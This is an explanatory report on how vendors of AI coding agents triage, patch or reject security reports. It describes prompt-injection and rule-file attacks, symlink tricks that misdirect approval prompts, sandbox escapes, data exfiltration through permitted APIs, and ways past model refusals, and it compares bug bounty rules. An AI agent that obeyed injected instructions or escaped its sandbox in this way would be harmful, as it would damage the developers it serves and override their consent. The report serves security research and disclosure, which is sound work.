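# How vendors of AI coding agents handle reported security flaws: patches, downgrades and refusals

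## What happens to a security report about a coding agent?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits code, runs commands and uses tools on a developer's behalf. Among the best known are Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and GitHub Copilot. When a developer types a request such as "add a login page", the agent reads through the project, plans the work, installs what it needs, edits files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. It usually does this on the developer's own machine and, unless something restricts it, with the developer's privileges, so it can open or delete any file the developer can.

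A coding agent also reads a lot of text that the developer never wrote, including downloaded packages, instruction files shared by other people, web pages, and bug reports from strangers. Since 2025, outside researchers have reported many flaws that let such text steer an agent into harmful actions or let the agent get past its own limits. Some vendors patch the flaw and publish a notice, some patch it and say nothing, some agree that there is a problem but rate it as minor, and some reply that the product is working as designed. To judge these responses, readers need to know roughly how the agents' protections work and what happens to a report after a researcher sends it.

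### How a coding agent works and what protects its user

The language model inside a coding agent cannot access files by itself. It generates a request to use a tool, and the ordinary software around it carries out or rejects the request. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed eight widely used agents and found similar components in nearly all of them: tools for reading and writing files, a tool for running terminal commands, and support for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are helper programs that give the agent extra tools or data. The agent normally works inside one project folder, called the workspace.

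An attack can fail because the model ignores the attacker's text or because the surrounding software blocks the action the model attempts. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) bases its survey of 39 papers on this distinction. It argues that an attacker who fools the model gains nothing if the software blocks the action, and that even a perfectly well-behaved model can do damage if nothing constrains it. The software adds three layers of protection to the model's own resistance: folder trust, the approval prompt and the sandbox.

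Folder trust is a check in which the agent asks the user, when they open a project, whether they trust its contents. It matters because a project can carry settings that take effect as soon as the agent loads them. Claude Code shows a dialog the first time someone starts it in a new folder. Rashidi describes a flaw in older versions of Claude Code, since patched, that let the program run a project's code before the user had answered.

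The approval prompt is a dialog that asks the user to allow one action. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in manual mode can read project files without asking but must ask before it edits a file or runs most commands. People get used to clicking yes, and Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these prompts. The company also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and slipped one clearly dangerous command into the prompts each tester saw. Only 13.6% refused it, and the figure fell to about 5% late in long sessions. A classifier, which is a separate model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

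Those testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic published the numbers to justify a product change, but the gap is still very large. Since August 2026 the classifier has replaced most approval prompts by default on several of Anthropic's plans. Even after a round of hardening against attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company, it missed 7% of them.

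The sandbox limits which files, networks and programs the agent's commands can reach, and the operating system enforces it whatever the model or the user decides. Anthropic argues in *Beyond permission prompts* that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. An agent with open network access could send private keys to a stranger, and an agent that can write anywhere could escape the sandbox by changing files outside it.

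Products differ in how much of this they turn on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a developer's machine starts in a sandbox that limits writing to the workspace and blocks network access, and it may stay read-only until the user trusts the folder. Claude Code also asks before its file tools leave the folder, but Anthropic warns that this boundary is only a prompt, and that unless the user turns on sandboxing, a command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. So a report that the agent wrote a file outside the workspace could describe a broken technical limit in one product and documented behaviour in another.

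### Prompt injection, and why nobody has fully fixed it

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as instructions. It is direct when the attacker types into the prompt, and indirect when the text arrives in a file, web page or tool result. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a harmless example. A recruiter's tool asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has given instructions to a system they never had access to.

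A coding agent might act on a hidden instruction in a project's instruction file. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that a person can read a chatbot's bad answer and reject it, whereas an agent may already have run the command. They planted 314 different malicious instructions in shared rule files, then gave ordinary coding tasks to versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot from 2025. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the setup.

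Databases once had a similar-looking problem, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it with queries that keep the command and the visitor's text separate. David C argues that language models have no such separation. The developer's request, the project's files and the contents of a web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and the model predicts what comes next. Training can make the model more likely to follow the developer and ignore the web page, but it cannot guarantee this. He concludes that injection may never have a complete cure, and that designers should restrict what a model can do if an injection succeeds.

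Models had improved by 2026, but defences inside the model still could not guarantee protection against prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports this lack of a guarantee, but does not claim that such defences always fail. It quotes OpenAI's view that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and gives Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. An attacker who adapts after each failure succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

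Newer models appear to resist attacks very well when the attacks do not adapt. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs in July 2026 in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newer models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with an automatic reviewer. But the attackers had prepared those attempts in advance, against an older Claude model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from November, describes a test in which a group of attacking agents could try up to 320 times in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the study, withstood the attacks in 66% of the scenarios, while three open-weight models did so in 1%.

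These percentages do not predict real break-ins, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally sit outside the Gemini models, and the attackers only had to trigger a random, mostly innocuous tool call. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* also noted that recorded incidents remained fairly few in August 2026, when the security foundation OWASP put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for the third year running. The DeepMind result does show that a persistent attacker can still succeed against the best model they tested.

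If a report shows only that the model followed hidden instructions, the vendor has no line of code to correct and has already warned its customers that this can happen. A working sandbox escape, however, would contradict Anthropic's statement that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated".

### One report, from submission to publication

In an invented example, Noor, an independent researcher, studies a coding agent named Tern. Tern asks permission before writing outside the workspace, except when the project's files are arranged in a certain way. An attacker could publish such a project with hidden instructions that change files elsewhere on the computer of anyone who opens it in Tern.

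Noor works alone and hopes for a reward and some credit. Many others who report such flaws work for security firms, which usually sell products that protect against the kind of problem they describe, so a striking publication is worth money to them. Tern's vendor has the opposite interest, in making the flaw look minor. These interests don't settle who is right about a given flaw, but they can affect how each side describes it.

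Noor writes to the vendor privately. Some vendors take reports by email, and many use a bug bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which receives and sorts reports and often handles rewards. Anthropic uses HackerOne for Claude Code. *Security in Claude Code* (2026), an outside guide to the product, summarises the terms, which require reporters to include the steps that reproduce the flaw and to publish only after the fix.

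The first person to read the report may be a triager, an analyst employed by a platform rather than the vendor to sort incoming reports. *Submission states & close reasons*, from the platform Intigriti, describes how the triager tries to reproduce the flaw, checks whether it fits the programme's scope, and then forwards the report or closes it. Noor's report could therefore be closed before any of Tern's engineers has seen it. HackerOne (2025) wrote that its analysts already used an AI system, Hai, to summarise reports, and that Hai could come to make and justify many of the decisions about invalid and duplicate ones.

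Suppose the triager cannot reproduce the flaw and asks Noor for more detail. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a report that waits more than 30 days for an answer closes automatically as Informative. In other cases, a reviewer chooses that label after considering the report. Noor answers in time, the triager reproduces the flaw, and the report goes to the vendor for a second review, where both the outcome and the severity can still change.

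GitLab, which makes software for developers, describes how its engineers do that second review in a handbook page called *HackerOne Process*. They "trust but verify" the triager's work, deciding whether the report is out of scope, a feature, informative or a duplicate. If the report is valid and in scope, they calculate its severity with CVSS, the standard formula, which gives a score from 0 to 10.

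Tern's engineers accept the report, write a fix and ask Noor to test it. If the fix works, they close the report as Resolved. If somebody later finds a way around the fix, HackerOne treats the bypass as a new report.

The vendor may publish an advisory, a public notice that identifies the flaw, the versions that had it and the version that fixes it. The flaw may also get a CVE, a public identifier that scanners and security teams use to track it. The CVE programme authorises organisations to assign these identifiers, and the vendor is often one of them. Noor can also publish her own account, but under the usual custom, called coordinated disclosure, she waits until the fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed.

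### What the closing labels mean

Many reports stop earlier than Noor's, and the labels under which they stop are easy to misread.

"Duplicate" means that somebody reported the flaw earlier or that the vendor already knew of it. Duplicates are common when many people examine the same few products. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with a category for coding agents, several attempts against Claude Code and Codex repeated flaws that the vendor already knew about, according to Rashidi. The second researcher cannot tell from the label whether a fix is coming. Under Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses*, a duplicate inherits the status of the original report, which may describe a flaw the vendor has decided not to fix.

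"Not applicable" is the harshest of the ordinary labels. On HackerOne, it means the report contains no valid, reproducible issue and shows no effect on security, and the researcher loses five reputation points. On Bugcrowd, it means the report does not apply to the product.

"Informative" is a vaguer label, which HackerOne uses for reports that contain valid information but require no action. Vendors often apply it to reports outside the programme's scope or about issues they have already disclosed, and also, in HackerOne's words, "to imply accepted risk". A report with this label may still describe a real flaw. The label doesn't affect the researcher's reputation.

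Bugcrowd's version is "Informational", which replaced "Won't Fix" as the label for reports that were technically true but that the vendor did not intend to act on. Bugcrowd explained in *The Informational Revolution* that some customers, for legal or compliance reasons, did not want a record implying that something was wrong and that they were "deliberately choosing not to fix it". A customer might also believe that there was nothing to fix. The new label covers both situations, which is convenient for vendors, but an outsider cannot tell which one applies.

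Bugcrowd announced at the same time that Informational would count as an accepted outcome. Its guide for vendors lists the label under "accepted", for reports that are reproducible but will not lead to a fix. Its guide for researchers, *Understanding Substates*, lists the label under "rejected", though it marks such reports as valid. A vendor and a researcher who each follow their own guide could therefore disagree about whether the vendor had accepted a report.

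### Five decisions that look like one

The trouble with a single label is that Tern's maker has at least five things to decide about Noor's report.

1. Does the report qualify for a reward? This depends on the programme's scope rules and on whether anybody got there first.
2. Is the behaviour a vulnerability? This depends on the threat model, the vendor's statement of which attackers and situations its product has to withstand.
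3. How severe is it?
4. Will the behaviour change?
5. Will the vendor tell users?

The answers influence one another, but none of them fixes the rest. Here are six ways in which the same report could end.

| What Tern's maker does | Reward | Vulnerability | Severity | Behaviour changes | Users told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays Noor, fixes the flaw, publishes an advisory and a CVE | Yes | Yes | High | Yes | Yes |
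| Closes her report as a duplicate, then fixes and announces the flaw | No | Yes | High | Yes | Yes |
| Pays her, notes that the victim must open a hostile project, ships a silent fix | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes | No |
| Closes the report as Informative, then tightens the file check in a later release without explanation | No | No | None given | Yes | No |
| Declares the behaviour intended and adds a warning to the documentation | No | No | None given | No | Yes |
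| Pays her and accepts the risk without comment | Yes | Yes | Medium | No | No |

The four yes-or-no questions alone allow sixteen combinations of answers, none of them contradictory. For example, a vendor can pay a goodwill bonus for a report of something it does not consider a vulnerability. It can also rank such a report as urgent for its engineers, so a report can have a severity rating without being classed as a vulnerability.

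This is why both sides in a dispute can tell the truth and still seem to contradict each other. If Noor complains that nobody warned Tern's users and the vendor replies that it fixed the problem in March, the vendor has answered a different complaint. If Noor sees "Informative" and writes that the vendor refuses to fix the flaw, she may be wrong, because the label records what the vendor decided to do with the report, and the vendor may still patch the flaw later. The vendor makes the same kind of mistake if it cites the missing reward as evidence that there was never a vulnerability.

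Real outcomes are just as mixed. Lee and colleagues listed 15 issues that they had reported to vendors by September 2025. Two had fixes and CVEs, three were marked as duplicates in the table (two in the paper's text), and the other ten were listed only as "reported". They left further issues off the list because the vendors considered the behaviour intended and would not change it. The vendors' main reason was that the attack starts with something the user does, such as fetching a web page. Users might still want to know that fetching a page can have this effect, and it is unclear from the vendors' reply whether anyone will tell them.

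## What counts as a vulnerability in a tool built to run commands?

In most software, remote code execution is among the worst flaws a researcher can find, because it lets an outsider run a program of their choice on someone else's machine. But a coding agent routinely runs programs on its user's machine, and strangers wrote many of them, because its work includes installing other people's packages. OpenAI faced this problem early with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets a model run Python in a sandbox. Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* quotes the company's 2024 rules, which put running code inside the sandbox out of scope because it was "an intended product feature". Researchers who thought their code had escaped the sandbox had to include output showing which machine it had reached.

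Security engineers usually ask whether an attacker crossed a security boundary, a line the product enforces between parties with different rights. On an ordinary website, visitors may read pages but only the owner may run programs on the server, so a visitor who runs one has crossed the boundary. A coding agent on a laptop blurs that boundary because it acts with the user's rights whether the idea for a command came from the user, the model or a stranger's text file. Suppose a hidden instruction gets Tern, the invented agent in Noor's report, to delete a project's tests. The user deliberately gave Tern the power to delete files in the workspace, so Tern has stayed within its permissions even though the user never wanted the tests deleted.

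Whether a behavior counts as a vulnerability depends heavily on what the vendor has promised. In one 2026 version of Claude Code's documentation, Anthropic wrote that write operations were "strictly confined to the project scope" and called this "a clear security boundary". That is hard to reconcile with its warning that the limit is only a prompt unless the user turns on sandboxing.

### A persuaded model, a failed protection and an ordinary bug

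When an injection ends badly, it helps to ask where an engineer would go to repair the problem.

Sometimes the model's judgement was the only safeguard, and the attacker's text got past it. Johann Rehberger tested Antigravity, Google's coding agent, shortly after its launch in November 2025. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, he reports that the models refused some obviously malicious commands until he found ways around the refusals. He considers such refusals suggestions, "not a security boundary", and sees the flaw as Google's having so few other safeguards. Vendors can agree that a refusal is not a security boundary and conclude that getting past one is therefore not a vulnerability.

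In other cases, the software should have stopped a manipulated model and didn't. Claude Code's list of commands that it could run without approval was once so broad that an agent could read a file and send its contents over the network. *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic's notice in the OSV vulnerability database, states that reliable exploitation requires untrusted content in the model's context. Anthropic treated the prompt injection as a precondition and the list as the flaw, which has a CVE and a severity score of 7.1 (High). The security firm Adversa AI made the same argument about a different permission flaw in Claude Code. It conceded that the model caught some of its malicious tests but insisted that the flaw "exists regardless of the LLM layer" (Townsend, SecurityWeek).

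An injection can also trigger a conventional bug, one that would be a flaw in any program. According to Rashidi, one entry at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 defeated Codex because Codex didn't neutralize special sequences in its input. Some of these bugs can be exploited without persuading the model. Until version 2.0.65, Claude Code let a hostile project send out the user's Anthropic API key, a credential for paid access to the models, before the user had confirmed that they trusted the project.

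Some reports fit more than one description. A researcher known as Wunderwuzzi got Claude to collect a user's private data inside a sandbox and upload it to the researcher's own Anthropic account. The upload used Anthropic's Files API, which the sandbox's network restrictions evidently permitted. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic first called this a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability, but later acknowledged that such bugs were in scope. The later answer seems right, because a network restriction meant to keep a user's data from strangers has failed if a stranger gets the data, even by an approved route.

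### How far does a vendor trust its own model?

A vendor that trusts its model can treat a command or folder the model chooses as if the user had chosen it, but one that thinks attackers can manipulate the model has to consider that the choice may be an attacker's. A vendor could go further and assume that the model might act against the user even without an attacker.

*Codex has sandbox bypass due to bug in path configuration logic* (September 2025), an OpenAI advisory on GitHub, describes a flaw that let Codex treat a folder named by the model as the area where commands could write, even if that folder lay outside the one where the user had started. The flaw would be a nuisance if the model were trusted. OpenAI called it a sandbox bypass and released a fix, and the advisory carries a High severity rating, which makes it fairly clear that OpenAI does not assume the model can be trusted.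 The flaw did not affect the block on network access.

OpenAI rejected a later report about Codex's sandbox. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security firm TrendAI that reports flaws to vendors, told OpenAI in February 2026 that a repository containing malicious JavaScript could run code outside the sandbox. The timeline in *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) shows that OpenAI reproduced the behaviour by 6 April but ruled the report out of scope for its bug bounty a week later. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it did not accept bounties and asked for a fix date. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default Codex product surface, and the Zero Day Initiative published on 28 April.

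According to the reporter, who gives only one side of the exchange, OpenAI explained why it would not pay and suggested that fewer users were exposed. Neither point shows whether the sandbox had failed for the people who did use that part of the product.

Google's default for Antigravity at launch relied much more on the model, which Rehberger found decided whether a terminal command was safe enough to run without asking the user. GitHub takes the opposite approach with its MCP server, which gives agents access to GitHub data. The server labels some tools as read-only, but GitHub calls these labels "advisory metadata" and "not an authorization control we enforce". GitHub relies instead on the user's access token to control which data and actions are available.

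The reward rules barely address the model itself as an adversary. OpenAI (2026) comes closest in the Safety Bug Bounty it opened in March, which accepts some reports of an agent doing plausible and material harm even if no attacker caused it. Treating the model as an adversary may change little for a sandbox, since an attacker in full control of a model can have it attempt whatever a hostile model would. But it would change the argument about blame, because a vendor could not reply that the user should have avoided a malicious project when none was involved.

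### The written rules

The programmes are most consistent on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its content rules. Anthropic's bug bounty rules of 7 May 2026 excluded them. OpenAI excludes them even from its safety bounty. Google left them out of the AI reward programme it launched in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

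Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives practical reasons for keeping jailbreaks out of its bug bounty programme. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, and it is hard to decide when two of them are duplicates. These are good reasons when a programme pays the first person to report each bug. Jailbreak findings can still be useful, and Anthropic has paid for some separately. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks against a new safety system.

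The programmes differ more on indirect injection. Microsoft's rules cover its Copilot assistants rather than coding agents, but they contain a test that others could apply.

| Programme | When an injection can qualify | Related exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bug bounty, May 2026 | The report demonstrates a vulnerability in Anthropic's code or infrastructure | Jailbreaks and harmful content; effects of file edits in a mode that accepts edits automatically |
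| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Attacker's text makes a victim's agent do harm or leak data at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks |
| Google AI programme, October 2025 | The attack changes a victim's account or data, or leaks sensitive information without approval | Injections and jailbreaks reported as content problems |
| Microsoft Copilot, May 2026 | The attack affects the security of someone besides the attacker | Types of flaw for which Microsoft is already investigating "broad mitigations" |
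| GitHub's MCP server | The server returns data or performs an action beyond the limits of the user's token | Text in a repository or issue influencing what a model does |

Suppose a hidden instruction in a public bug report gets an agent to copy text from a developer's private project into a public one, using a token that covers both. This doesn't qualify as a vulnerability under GitHub's rule, because the server did only what the token allowed. A comparable leak in a Google product could qualify under Google's 2025 criteria. OpenAI would want to know how often the attack worked. The leak would easily meet Microsoft's test, because the victim is someone other than the attacker.

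GitHub has a reasonable argument. Its server receives a valid token and a permitted request, and has no way to detect that a stranger's text prompted the request. The agent's maker is better placed to prevent the leak, as is the user, who could issue a narrower token. But the user has still lost private code, and a rejection from GitHub doesn't show that every other part of the system worked properly.

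OpenAI's 50% threshold is useful for checking that a report is real but is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works on one developer in twenty would fail the test, but someone who planted it in a popular package could still reach many developers. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 also showed that repeated attempts help an attacker.

Google was willing to pay for reports of what a prompt injection could do to a victim, but treated manipulating the model by itself as a content problem. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among the programme's exclusions, but according to NoypiGeeks, Google wanted reports of injections that could make a Google Home device unlock someone's front door or send a summary of a person's emails to an unauthorised account.

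Google offered up to $20,000 for flaws in its most important products and up to $15,000 for a group that included Jules, another of its coding agents. Microsoft's Copilot rewards ranged from $250 to $30,000, according to Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that OpenAI's safety bounty covers Codex and pays up to $7,500. DIGIT gives a maximum of $100,000 for the company's security bounty. A researcher who finds a borderline flaw in Codex therefore has a strong financial reason to call it a security vulnerability, and OpenAI has a financial reason to disagree. Anthropic may pay $100 for another kind of borderline report, one that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation.

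### Anthropic's exclusion for symbolic links

A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so a program that writes to the link changes the other file. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) describes how a hostile project could use such links to make an approval prompt show one destination while the change goes to another. The triager on HackerOne closed the report about Claude Code as out of scope, citing an exclusion for symbolic links. Adversa AI thought this exclusion was for a developer's own links and did not cover those an attacker had placed in a project, but it conceded that Anthropic's reading was also defensible.

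The scope page of Anthropic's older disclosure programme excluded "using aliased commands, symlinks or other environment-specific settings to bypass permission prompts", as quoted by a commenter in Armor1AI's discussion thread *Claude Code CVE-2026-39861*. The phrase "environment-specific settings" partly supports Adversa AI's position, because a link that arrives inside a stranger's project is not really a setting of the developer's environment. But the exclusion explicitly names symbolic links and makes no exception for those an attacker supplies.

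Anthropic (2026) closed the older programme to new reports on 7 May. The main rules of its replacement do not mention symbolic links, but neither did those of the old one, which listed the exclusion on a separate page.

The exclusion also covered only permission prompts. NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a different flaw, which let Claude Code read a file through a link even when the user had forbidden it to read that file. That flaw got a CVE and a patch. The flaw named in the discussion thread's title, which involved a link that led out of the sandbox, also got a CVE. Anthropic seems to take sandbox escapes seriously whatever the method. It validated one that CodeAnt AI reported on macOS, scored it 7.7 and paid a bounty.

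Anthropic's current rules refer to "vulnerabilities bypassing the Claude Code permission modal", meaning the approval prompt for commands. This wording doesn't support the possible defense that a sandbox is a boundary and a prompt is only a convenience. Anthropic has also announced a project to fix these vulnerabilities more thoroughly. It still welcomes reports during that work, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates if the project is going to fix them anyway.

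### Known issues, and Antigravity's launch

Google's answer to Antigravity's early critics fell between a fix and a refusal. According to Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025), Google had already stated in the terms of use at launch that the product was "known to have certain security limitations", and had identified data theft and unauthorised code execution among the risks.

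In May 2025, Rehberger reported flaws in Windsurf, a coding tool whose code Google licensed for about $2.4 billion. Six months later, he found several of the same flaws in Google's Antigravity. He writes that Google began to document the problems publicly only after researchers had started to report them, and he guesses that Antigravity's launch caught Google's security team off guard.

According to Willison (2025), a page on Google's site for bug hunters listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues that Google was working to fix and would not reward. Google (2023) had already written that "issues that we already know about are not eligible for reward".

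Publishing a known-issue page is more candid than refusing a report. Google admitted that the behaviour was undesirable and promised to change it, and anyone who found the page could take precautions. A page also makes sense if it prevents dozens of reports of the same missing approval prompt. But if it lists a whole category of attack, a new bug in that category can be mistaken for a known one.

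The report in deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) seems to have been affected by this problem. Deadbits had found that injected text could exploit the wording of Antigravity's own system prompt to trigger the agent's tools. Google replied that this was expected behaviour or a known issue, and out of scope. The issue it linked to concerned data leaks through image addresses, which deadbits considered a little different. Google's two labels also have different implications for a fix, since a vendor has no reason to change behaviour it expects, whereas Google had promised to work on its known issues.

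*Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, by the security firm PromptArmor, shows how hidden text in an online programming guide could lead the agent to steal credentials through its browser. PromptArmor complained that Google's approach was to include a disclaimer, which is useful to a developer choosing a tool but doesn't help much once the agent has opened the guide.

Google did not list everything as a known issue, however. ndevtk (2026), in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)*, quotes the known-issues page as saying "please file a report" if the agent ran terminal commands after the user had turned off automatic execution. Google therefore treated an agent running commands at its own discretion as a known issue only when the user's settings allowed it.

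Some later decisions fit this approach. CyberScoop reported that Pillar Security got code to run despite Antigravity's secure mode, the strictest setting Google offered, by combining prompt injection with the tool's ability to create files. Google patched that flaw. According to Lumia Security's *The Space Race*, Google dismissed one of the firm's reports because its policy was to ignore attacks that start on the victim's own machine, but it did not dismiss a second. Google also closed one early report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and reopened it after publication, according to Agentpedia.

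Anthropic's project on approval prompts and Microsoft's exclusion for flaws awaiting broad mitigations work much like Google's list. All three let a vendor repair a design once instead of paying for every way around it. Anthropic's is the most careful, because it labels a report a "duplicate" only if the planned work will fix the reported flaw. Until that work is finished, a researcher has to trust the company's judgment on whether it will.

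### The MCP dispute and "by design"

When the security firm OX Security reported a problem in MCP itself, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was by design. This is a firmer answer than "known issue" because it implies there is nothing to fix.

An agent starts a local MCP server by running a command from a configuration file, so whoever writes that file can choose what runs on the machine. This is a feature when the developer wrote the file, but it can let an attacker run commands when the file came with a stranger's project or the attacker got the agent to change it.

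Anthropic's documentation gives users much of the responsibility for the MCP servers they choose. The company "does not manage or audit any MCP servers", according to a 2025 version. But Claude Code shows a separate approval prompt for servers that a project supplies, although some sessions skip it. So Anthropic regards a stranger's configuration as a risk, and handles that risk in Claude Code outside MCP itself.

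This division has some merit, since a protocol for connecting programs has no obvious way to determine who wrote a configuration file. But it requires every company that builds on MCP to add its own check, and users of a product without one are exposed. Anthropic's reply that the behaviour is "by design" establishes that it is intentional, but not whether the design is safe enough for the products that depend on it.

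### An outside definition from Pwn2Own

The rules of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 give a definition of a vulnerability that no agent vendor wrote. The Zero Day Initiative added a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. According to Rashidi, a contestant had to exploit a vulnerability in the agent by having it interact with something the contestant controlled, such as a web page, a repository or a media file, during a common coding task. The organisers excluded "model jailbreaks or prompt outputs that do not cross security boundaries" and any attack that needed "unsafe or permission-less modes".

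The organisers have their own interests, since TrendAI sells security products and a contest needs successful attacks. Even so, most vendors would welcome the contest's exclusions. Contestants earned nothing for only persuading a model or for attacking a user who had switched the protections off. The second exclusion is close to Anthropic's rule that users who let Claude Code edit files automatically are responsible if other software then runs those files.

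Contestants still broke all three agents. The Codex bug earned $40,000, more than five times the maximum in OpenAI's safety bounty, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Across every category, the contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws. Some attempts against Claude Code and Codex repeated flaws that the vendors evidently already knew about, yet the attacks still worked in Berlin.

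Under Pwn2Own's rules, opening an attacker's repository could count as ordinary use of a coding agent. Google, by contrast, declined Adversa AI's report, arguing that a user who clones a malicious project and approves a command is attacking themselves. Anthropic's triager similarly argued that a user who accepts folder trust becomes responsible for the folder's contents. The rules Rashidi quotes don't make clear whether an attack would still count if the user also had to click "approve" on a misleading prompt.

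## Does a user's approval make the outcome the user's responsibility?

Google and Anthropic turned down Adversa AI's report about symbolic links for much the same reason. The victim had opened a hostile project, trusted it and approved a command, so what happened next was up to the victim. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The user trusted the folder.
2. The user approved the action.
3. Therefore, whatever the action did was the user's decision, and the product worked as it should.

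Much of this argument is right. No coding agent can protect someone who knowingly tells it to run a hostile program, and a vendor can't accept blame for every command its users approve. But the conclusion also depends on a premise that vendors rarely state, which is that the user knew roughly what each approval would allow. Three disclosures from 2026 test this premise. GhostApproval and SymJack concern approval of a single action, and TrustFall concerns the decision to trust a folder.

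### GhostApproval: one file in the prompt, another on the disk

*GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security firm Wiz on 8 July 2026, describes the same trick in six products. A hostile project contains a symbolic link that looks like an ordinary settings file but points to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine, such as the one that controls who may log in remotely. The project also contains instructions for the agent to update the settings. The agent follows the link and changes the sensitive file, which can give the attacker control of the machine.

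The six products differed in what they showed the user, and when.

| Product | What the user saw | Reported in 2026 | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt naming the link | 14 February | Closed as Informative on 15 February |
| Antigravity | A prompt naming the link | 26 February | Fixed on 22 May |
| Cursor | A proposed edit naming the link | 27 February | Fixed, with a CVE, on 5 June |
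| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button, after the write | 5 March | Fixed on 27 May; CVE on 23 June |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons, after the write | 2 March | Acknowledged receipt on 23 June |
| Augment | Nothing | 12 and 14 February | Acknowledged receipt on 24 February |

Wiz praised Amazon, Google and Cursor for promptly fixing the flaw, which took them 12 to 14 weeks. Cognition, the company behind Windsurf, took 16 weeks to confirm that it had the report. Wiz heard nothing further from Cognition or Augment before publication. Clinesec's *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain* reports that Augment later told the trade publication SC Media that it had reproduced the findings, considered the behaviour expected and would not issue a patch.

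Wiz wrote that a majority of the vendors had treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, but only three of the six did, which is half. One of those three, Google, owns Wiz, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*, and Wiz sells a product that detects this attack. None of this makes the test results wrong, and Amazon and Cursor accepted them too. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a test.

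Anthropic answered within a day that the report "falls outside our current threat model". It described the scenario as a user "explicitly confirming a permission prompt" in a trusted directory that contained a malicious link. This description omits the prompt's wording. Claude Code displayed "Make this edit to project_settings.json?", but the edit went into a different file.

So the second premise is true only in a narrow sense. The user approved an edit to a named file, but the agent made an edit the user had never seen described. If a banking app asked a customer to approve a payment to the gas company and then sent the money to a stranger, few people would say the customer had approved the payment to the stranger.

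Anthropic could not easily have replied that the product had no way to know where the link led. According to Wiz, the model's reasoning identified the file as a link to Claude's settings just before the prompt appeared. (Wiz also quotes a remark about a different configuration file, which it attributes to Claude Code in one passage and to Augment in another, probably by mistake.) The software around the model could also have checked the link itself, since looking up where a link leads is a routine operation.

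### When did Claude Code start warning about links?

Wiz reported that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 on follow the link and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. It asked whether its report had led to the change, and Anthropic declined to comment. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic said it had added the warning after an internal review, in version 2.1.32, which shipped on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. It also said the refusal to comment had been an automatic reply from its triage system.

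But Wiz says it tested version 2.1.42. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates that version to 13 February, eight days after Anthropic says it shipped the warning and one day before Wiz sent its report. Wiz therefore had the latest release, which should have contained the warning, but the prompt Wiz recorded did not include one.

The changelog entry for version 2.1.32 doesn't mention links. This is weak evidence, because companies leave things out of changelogs, although Anthropic listed a fix for a different symbolic-link bypass later that spring. A possibly more useful entry, from 19 February, describes an improvement to "path safety" prompts, which from then on showed the reason for a restriction "instead of a bare prompt with no context". One guess is that the code from 5 February detected some suspicious paths and stopped to ask, but users saw no explanation until two weeks later. Alternatively,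 the warning may have missed the kind of link Wiz used, or Wiz may have recorded the wrong version.

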